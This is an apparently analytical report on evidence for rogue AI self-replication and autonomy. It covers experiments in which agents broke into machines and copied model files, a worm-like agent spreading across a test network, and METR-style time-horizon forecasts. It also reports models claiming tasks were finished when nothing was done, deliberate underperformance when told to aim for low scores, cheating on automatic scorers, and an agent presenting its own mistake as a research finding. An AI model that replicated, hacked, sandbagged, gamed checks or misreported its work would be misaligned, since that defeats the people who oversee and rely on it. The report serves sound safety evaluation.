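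Claude's rise from 6 to 81 percent came almost entirely from the steps after the break-in, and mostly reflects a better ability to install and run a large piece of software on an unfamiliar machine. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the model's files in only 8. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs and transferred the files in all of them. The targets were too easy to show whether the newer model was the better hacker. Each had one planted weakness and no defences, and kept its login details where real web applications rarely keep them.

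The Claude and GPT agents copied a Qwen model, since their own files stay on their developers' servers. To replicate itself, a rogue Claude would first have to steal its own files, and Air and colleagues did not test whether it could. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself. From a single prompt, it spread along a chain of four rented machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy breaking into the next machine. The researchers then stopped it. They had told the agent where to find each target and made sure every machine had a suitable chip. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that have such chips and that current models can reach and break into.

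Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, let an AI agent choose its own targets. In each of 15 trials at the University of Toronto, they released it into a closed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company network and left it alone for seven days. The agent ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics chip. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. It needed about five days to reach half of the machines. Only 44 percent of individual attacks succeeded, but new copies kept attacking machines where others had failed.

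The network was easy to attack. Every machine had at least one known kind of weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. The model kept making mistakes when it installed its copies, so the researchers built tools for that step. With them, it succeeded on 88 percent of the machines it had captured. In the main runs, the model behind the copies ran on a shared pool of chips. In a separate test, a copy managed to set up its own model on a captured machine in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

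Whether rogue copies multiply depends on how much they cost to run and how many of them defenders shut down. Running them on stolen machines costs almost nothing, and in this experiment nobody was shutting them down. The experiment shows that a small, free model is capable enough to spread under those conditions, but it provides almost no information about how many copies defenders would have to shut down to stop the spread.

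### Hacking tasks by length

AISI measures hacking skill separately from replication. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in spring 2026, expresses the same progress as a time horizon, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. The firm Lyptus Research found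 a similar pace in its own tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, and a horizon of about three hours for the best models at a 50 percent success rate.

By then, the best models were close to the maximum score on AISI's tests. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) processed per task. In larger simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that models would probably still improve with more. It keeps the lower limit because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for comparing models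 over time, but it makes the horizon a poor basis for claiming that a model cannot do something.

The larger simulations are two small company networks, in which the agent starts with a foothold and must carry out a long attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts, and the attack on the other, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. An earlier version that AISI tested had not completed both, so a finding about a model can go out of date without the model's name changing. Neither network had defenders, and AISI says the results do not show how these skills would work against defended systems.

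### What a pass or a failure proves

AISI claims only that a model which can't perform all the component tasks in RepliBench probably can't replicate, and that a model which can perform them all might still fail. One reason is that small chances of failure add up over a long chain of tasks. Another is that separate tests start each task from a position the evaluators have prepared. Separate tests of hacking and copying would have missed a failure in the experiment by Air and colleagues. One of the larger Qwen models took control of the target in 30 of 47 runs, but it started the second agent that was supposed to do the copying in only 15 of those 30.

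A model that lacks a skill necessary for a harm can't cause that harm, so a failed test can be more conclusive than a passed one. But a failure is conclusive only if the test brought out the model's full ability, the model was trying, and every route to the harm requires the missing skill. There are now examples of each of these assumptions being false.

Elicitation, or bringing out a model's full ability, depends heavily on the harness. Guan and colleagues argue that small open-weight models, which earlier evaluators had dismissed as too weak for serious hacking, reason well enough but lack detailed knowledge. They say a good harness can supply that knowledge when the model needs it. Their results fit this argument. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the model found the weakness and picked a suitable attack, but made a mistake in carrying it out. An evaluator with a basic harness might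 have concluded that the model couldn't hack.

How far this undermines the earlier verdicts depends on the scenario. A criminal who wants to release a worm can build a harness as the Toronto researchers did, so the higher figure applies to that danger. An agent that escapes by itself has no engineers to help it, so it would have to write such tools or take along the harness it was already running in. The freight company's agent runs in a harness designed for maintenance.

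RepliBench, for example, left out the route of breaking into machines. Every model failed its identity check, and in 2025 an evaluator could reasonably have counted this as a serious barrier to renting computing power. The Toronto agent never had to rent any, because it ran on machines it had broken into. AISI had allowed for omitted routes by limiting its claim to "the model we are considering", meaning its own breakdown of the problem. Stealing machines carries a risk that renting avoids, because each machine's owner may notice.

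Some models also refuse tasks or leave them undone. During RepliBench, Black and colleagues saw models report a task as finished without having done anything, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs. Its reported success rate of 33 percent excludes those refusals, and counting them lowers it to 15 percent. The 33 percent figure is the better measure of ability. Although the 15 percent figure describes how the model behaved in this experiment, it offers little reassurance about other situations, because refusals can be erratic. One of the Qwen models refused 62 percent of its runs against the first target and none against the second.

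Unlike a refusal, a deliberately bad performance would look like inability. To see whether models could perform badly on purpose, the Shanghai AI Laboratory told them to aim for particular scores on 200 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which normally answered about 90 percent correctly, came within 13 percentage points of the lower targets on average. This shows that some models can lower their scores when told to, but not that they do so on their own initiative.

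According to AISI figures cited by Air and colleagues, success on replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. More reassuringly, AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously, but this is evidence about what models tend to do and doesn't support the argument that they are unable to replicate.

### How good the published evidence is

Uuk and colleagues examined many of these doubts systematically in their review of 19 studies. Three of them independently graded each study as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on construct validity (measuring the right thing), content validity (covering all of it) and external validity, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments. On external validity, 24 were graded cautionary and one insufficient.

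Fixed rules turned the grades into verdicts. A single insufficient grade made a study's finding "speculative". Mostly cautionary grades made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the finding's direction, and mostly reasonable grades made it "highly" plausible or implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the findings for each property and checked how the verdicts would change if the graders were stricter or more generous.

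| Property | Assessments | Verdict | With strict grading | With generous grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that fits the training but not later use) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
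| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

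The overall verdict on loss of control, "weakly plausible", summarizes this table. Uuk and colleagues did not calculate it from the eight verdicts, because nobody has a validated account of how the properties combine. They also note that they favoured influential studies, which probably tilted the sample towards striking positive results. Even so, they graded no property "highly plausible".

The verdict on replication is "speculative" because it rests on two fairly good studies that split evenly, which the rules count as speculative. Pan and colleagues' study supported the claim that AI agents can replicate, and RepliBench counted against it. Both were graded reasonable for construct validity and cautionary on the other two criteria. The results may not conflict, however, because Pan and colleagues gave their agents a machine, while RepliBench tested whether agents could obtain and keep one.

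Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, matters for every other test because a model can't secretly hold back on a test unless it recognizes that it is being tested. The strongest of the 19 studies found that models failed at tasks requiring this awareness. That is somewhat reassuring about the models of the time, but the result is the least stable in the table because generous grading reverses it.

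Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so they covered no newer systems and did not grade the Toronto experiment or the one in which Claude's success rate reached 81 percent. Both experiments used undefended targets, so each would probably earn at most a cautionary grade for external validity. If their other grades matched those of the two earlier studies, three of the four studies would point towards an ability to replicate, and the verdict on replication would rise to "weakly plausible" under the review's rules.

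## Task length as a measure of autonomy, and its extrapolation

AISI's time horizons for hacking apply a method that METR introduced in March 2025 for software work in general. The method rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, which puts a three-second task and a thirty-hour one on the same scale. Test scores have no common unit across tests, and a test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. METR relied on the time scale when it judged that the risk from OpenAI's models would stay low for six months, so any error in the method would also affect that six-month estimate.

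### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven research-engineering tasks take eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

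METR timed hired professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, as they did the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timings. The professionals succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks, so an agent that succeeds half the time isn't obviously less reliable than they were.

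Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Where a task had a graded score, METR set a pass mark at roughly the human level, so that every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fitted a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit determines h and β. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

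p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

A task of length h has a 50 percent chance of success, so h is the 50 percent horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of length, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from 10 hours to 20. METR takes the 80 percent horizon from the same curve, at the length where the chance of success is 80 percent.

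A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. This matters for the rogue scenarios because much of the work of keeping a hidden copy running for a month may consist of small, separate chores, which require reliability more than a long horizon.

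### The gap between 50 and 80 percent

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate of the 50 percent horizon is about 12 hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The 80 percent horizon is about 70 minutes. These two numbers fix the whole curve. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, and 12 hours is 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, so

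β = log 4 / log 10.3 ≈ 0.6.

With this slope, making a task ten times longer divides the odds of success by about four.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considered a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (measured in human time). Success then decays as radioactive atoms do, with the 50 percent horizon as the half-life:

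p = 2^(−t / h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1 / 0.8) = 0.32h, so the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, more than three times the measured 80 percent horizon.

| Chance of success | Task length on METR's curve for Opus 4.6 | Task length with a constant failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 10 minutes |
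| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 20% | 123 hours | 28 hours |

The two models are set up to agree at 50 percent, and they differ everywhere else. METR's curve predicts a lower success rate than Ord's model on short tasks and a much higher one on very long tasks. The 99 percent row is an extrapolation, since Kwa and colleagues consider their data too limited to measure horizons confidently even at 95 percent.

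In the 2025 data, the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, not very far from Ord's factor of three. The gap was wider for some later models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent, the longest at the time, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Older models had about the same 80 percent horizon, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would have seen almost no progress.

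A flat curve can also occur when the agent isn't careless, because tasks of the same length can differ a great deal in how hard they are for an AI. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If tasks vary this much, an agent will fail some short ones every time and find some long ones easy, so its average success rate falls slowly with length.

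A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't imply a 50 percent chance that the freight company's agent could carry out a particular 12-hour escape. The chance might be close to zero or close to one, depending on whether the agent is good at that kind of work.

### From seven months to less than four

The 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date, fitted a straight line, and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. The researchers trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because a set of unusually hard tasks would lower every model's horizon together without changing the slope.

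In early 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its task suite, with 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more (the first version had 14 that long). The doubling time now depends heavily on where the trend starts. METR reported 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Part of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, since the old suite gave 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better, but says it probably drew the added tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

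The scale itself may also have exaggerated progress in one period. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models moved through this easier range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, at 40 minutes in December 2024. The scale probably accounts for some of the apparent speed of progress in those years, but it can't account for the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

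METR was running out of hard tasks by the time it tested Opus 4.6. To locate a model's horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Lee gives METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, so the task lengths that mattered most for measuring new models were the least well supported.

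*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at roughly 16 hours. When METR published the result in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Even as a rough figure, 16 hours by May was ahead of the trend from 2019 to 2025. Ajeya Cotra of METR calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

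METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, used tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and becoming harder to measure. At the start of the year, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* had put the growth in time horizons at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

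### Very long tasks, judgement and cheating

Epoch AI and METR built the MirrorCode benchmark to test much longer projects. In it, agents recreate whole programs without seeing the original code. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents the benchmark as a way to find the largest software project that AI can complete alone. The 25 target programs include command-line utilities, programming-language interpreters and cryptographic tools. A solution must reproduce the original program's output exactly, including on tests the agent never sees.

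According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 recreated a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. The researchers estimated that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. That is many times the longest horizon METR could measure with its tasks that spring. Opus 4.7 solved 56 percent of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 44 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32 percent. No model solved any of the largest tasks, though models that failed usually passed at least 90 percent of a program's tests.

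A model's time horizon can't be inferred from one success at a task of several weeks or from a few failures at short tasks. MirrorCode also suits AI unusually well, because the goal is completely specified and a computer can check the answer. The models may have seen some of the original programs in training, and although the researchers found no sign that memorization dominated the results, they could not rule out that it helped. Spending limits matter too. Existing software tests often allow $1 to $10 per task, while one of the largest MirrorCode tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. A failure under a $10 limit is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do work that would take a person weeks.

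METR's November update included some tasks whose results a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's account of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

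Reinforcement learning is a likely reason for the difference. It works best where a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration it found since 2024 may be smaller for work that is harder to verify. A rogue agent would need to do both kinds of work. It could easily test whether it had installed a model on a new server, but if it misjudged which hosting firm was least likely to investigate, it might find out only when the firm closed its account.

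Automatic scoring also lets agents cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses software and people to look for suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. In version 1.1 it also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to exploit. Undetected cheating inflates the measured horizon more when the curve is flatter. Suppose a fifth of a model's successes on 12-hour tasks were cheating, so that its true success rate at that length was 40 percent instead of 50. On a curve as flat as that of Opus 4.6, the true 50 percent horizon would be about 6 hours, half the measured one. But counting every cheating run as a failure may understate the horizon, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to finish the task honestly.

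### Turning the trend into a date

If a horizon of M hours doubles every d months, then after T months it has grown to M × 2^(T / d). It reaches a threshold of R hours when 2^(T / d) = R / M. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

T = d × log₂(R / M),

the formula that earlier gave the freight company its margin of 21 months.

An illustrative threshold is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd of the organisation 80,000 Hours that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's own index of its models' capabilities. Starting from 40 hours, models need two doublings to reach 160, which would take about 7 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 14 months at 7 months per doubling. Counting from December 2026, they would reach the threshold in July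 2027 at the faster rate or February 2028 at the slower one.

Kwa and colleagues made almost the same calculation in 2025, for a 167-hour horizon. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. They added that if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date would more likely be in 2027, or possibly late 2026. The 2027 date now looks more accurate than the central estimate, mainly because the doubling time is shorter.

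This answer is very sensitive to its inputs. In the table, the threshold stays at 160 hours while the starting point or the required reliability changes.

| Assumption | Current horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% success, as above | 40 hours | 2 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 50%, from the limit of METR's earlier tasks | 16 hours | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
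| 50%, from a much lower figure | 3 hours | 5.7 | 21 months | 40 months |
| 80%, if the gap is tenfold as for Opus 4.6 | 4 hours | 5.3 | 19 months | 37 months |
| 99%, with a constant failure rate | 35 minutes | 8.1 | 29 months | 57 months |
| 99%, with the slope of Opus 4.6 | 1 minute | 13.1 | 47 months | 92 months |

METR's test results suggest that AI will reach the threshold within about a year if a rogue agent needs only a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks, but in two to eight years if it needs a 99% chance. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the shape of the curve at high reliability, where METR has the least data.

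Measurement noise alone can move the forecast date by more than a year. If the interval for Opus 4.6 is right, its horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. At the faster rate, a 160-hour horizon would have been 18 months away if the true figure was 5 hours, and less than 5 months away if it was 66.

The three-hour row is based on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that the company's agents complete 46 percent of its own research tasks that take people two to four hours. However, this figure isn't directly comparable with METR's, which is based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to complete some real repair jobs on METR's own software. Three hours of work for an insider could therefore take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, a range that includes the 40 hours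 in the first row.

The threshold and the starting point must therefore both be based on how long tasks take people with similar expertise. If an analyst estimates that an escape would take a specialist 160 hours and compares this with a horizon measured on newcomers, the forecast date will be too early. Correcting for a factor of 5 to 18 adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the faster rate and 16 to 29 months at the slower one.

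A constant doubling time is also an assumption. A speed-up from automated AI research, or a slowdown from limits on computing power, would have little effect over two doublings but a large one over thirteen. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, thirteen of them would take 27 months instead of 47. The distant dates in the table are much less dependable than the near ones, and anyone reassured by the distant dates is assuming that the trend won't accelerate.

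### What the critics say, and METR's answers

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger people. One of his reasons is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he cites METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a computer scores every task, no other agents compete or cooperate, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences.

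METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and in a follow-up study it found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole. It defends the trend using results from Kwa and colleagues, who rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones.

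If this holds generally, Witkin's objection is a reason to expect a threshold later, but not to rule it out. A skill with a horizon one-tenth as long as the measured one reaches the same level 3.3 doublings later, which is one to two years. But even the messiest tasks in METR's suite were scored automatically, so the result doesn't extend to work that needs judgement. The rate of progress on such work is unknown, and the formula can't give a date without it. This seems the strongest reason to distrust a precise forecast, although it doesn't favour a late date over an early one.

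The same uncertainty applies to skills that METR hasn't tested. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A rogue agent would need to deceive companies and avoid investigators. If its horizon for these tasks were a hundred times shorter than for software, it would reach the threshold two to four years later.

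Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people drawn from its own circles. METR acknowledges that most of them had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and describes them as skilled professionals in the relevant fields. The sample is reasonable for short and middle-length tasks, where METR has hundreds of timings. The criticism is fair for tasks of eight hours or more, since version 1.1 had human timings for only five of them. Errors in the estimated lengths of these tasks could shift the newest models' horizons considerably, though probably by less than the confidence intervals allow.

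In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care METR put into its tasks and technical report, but consider the graph's premise flawed because they doubt that the time a person needs is a sensible measure of difficulty for a machine. Ord notes that people solve some simple spatial reasoning problems quickly and AI systems don't, while other tasks take people extremely long and AI systems very little time. Within METR's suite, though, task length predicts difficulty for AI systems well on average. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in average success between tasks. The relationship may not be as close outside software.

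Marcus and Davis also criticize the choice of a 50 percent success rate. Witkin observes that task lengths at 80 percent success have grown at the same rate but are much shorter. METR answers that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that faulty tasks would distort the result. If even one task in a hundred were impossible because of a design mistake, a perfect agent could score no more than 99 percent. METR also expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent, which have been very similar to each other.

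That answers the complaint about the trend but not the one about the level. The success rate that matters depends on the harm. An agent running payroll has to succeed nearly every time, and so does a rogue agent that can be caught after a single mistake. But an agent that can attack a thousand companies, and loses nothing when an attack fails, can do great damage with a success rate of 1 percent. The curve for Opus 4.6 predicts a 1 percent success rate on tasks more than two thousand times longer than its 50 percent horizon. No test includes tasks anywhere near that long, so the curve is unreliable there, but for harms of this kind the 50 percent bar is too strict rather than too lenient.

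## How AI performs in real work and AI research

Ordinary work is less tidy than METR's tests. Lee points out that what needs doing can be unclear, goals can change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. Since late 2025, companies and researchers have published several records of how agents perform on such work. Agents mostly do worse than their benchmark results would suggest, but they are improving fast.

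### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has published the most detailed record. Its researchers use coding agents all day. For a report in September 2026, OpenAI had an AI system review their sessions and judge which tasks had succeeded. The company grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

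In its November update, OpenAI reported that agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates differed greatly by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's own summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

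| Type of work | Estimated success |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

With differences this large, the average success rate depends heavily on which tasks researchers delegate. A team that delegated equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks would see 52 percent succeed. If it delegated three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the same model would succeed on 65.5 percent. OpenAI warns that changes in the mix of tasks may explain part of the improvement. Between January and August, its researchers made notably more use of agents for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work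 agents do best. But researchers also began to delegate more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate.

In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as successful. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, and an automatic judge may miss some of them.

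### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Epoch AI describes the tasks as multimedia projects that take people several days. In the first results, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent at high effort, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

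Epoch AI thought the first runs had probably understated the models' ability. But the best scores were still below 5 percent after the testers improved their setup, so weak early testing can explain only a little of the rise.

Epoch AI also built a test from its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models regular tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

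Work is acceptable only if it meets every requirement, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has a 65 percent chance of meeting each one independently, only about one attempt in 74 will pass. At 93 percent per requirement, nearly half will. The share of acceptable work can therefore stay close to zero for a long time and then climb quickly, which may partly explain the jump on the Remote Labor Index.

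In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. But Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models learn to do, models will keep failing the remaining ones however much they improve.

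### Are benchmark trends 33 times too optimistic?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in practice. He starts with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon, so an analyst can estimate a new model's horizon from its score.

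Naam compares such estimates with OpenAI's data and with a similar chart, covering only one period, that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini Argon. He finds that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The corresponding estimates from the index are about nine hours (33 times longer) and six hours (41 times longer). He estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, was off by more than a hundredfold.

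Ambiguous requests can't explain much of the gap at OpenAI. Naam already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and he says his conclusions hold under different assumptions about these.

A bigger problem is that METR and the companies may base their human times on people with different levels of familiarity with the code. METR times newcomers to a project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If the companies' estimates assume a researcher who knows the code well, this difference alone would shrink OpenAI's 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold and replies that the gap is larger than that. He is right, but the remaining gap is much smaller, and messier tasks could plausibly account for it.

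Naam's result also depends on his choice of an 80 percent success rate. A rough check is to fit METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, using task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the groups' midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

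The October figure for 80 percent success agrees with Naam's 16 minutes. The gap is smaller at 50 percent. Benjamin Todd estimates 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, which is 14 to 18 times OpenAI's figure if he means 50 percent success. Differences in how people's time is counted could explain that entire gap.

Naam bases his claim that the gap is growing on OpenAI's 80 percent horizon between June and October. In the table, OpenAI's agents improved far more slowly at 80 percent than benchmarks would predict, but at 50 percent they improved at a rate between METR's long-run trend and its recent one. A likely reason is that agents became able to do many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The slow growth at 80 percent could also be partly an artefact. If OpenAI misjudges how long tasks would take people, some hard tasks end up among the short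 ones, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80 percent horizon most. The table's lower row is also much less certain than the upper one, because 16 minutes is far outside the range of two to eight hours that the table starts from.

The doubling time matters more than the size of the gap. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, which would take 18 months at 3.6 months each or eight years at 19 months each.

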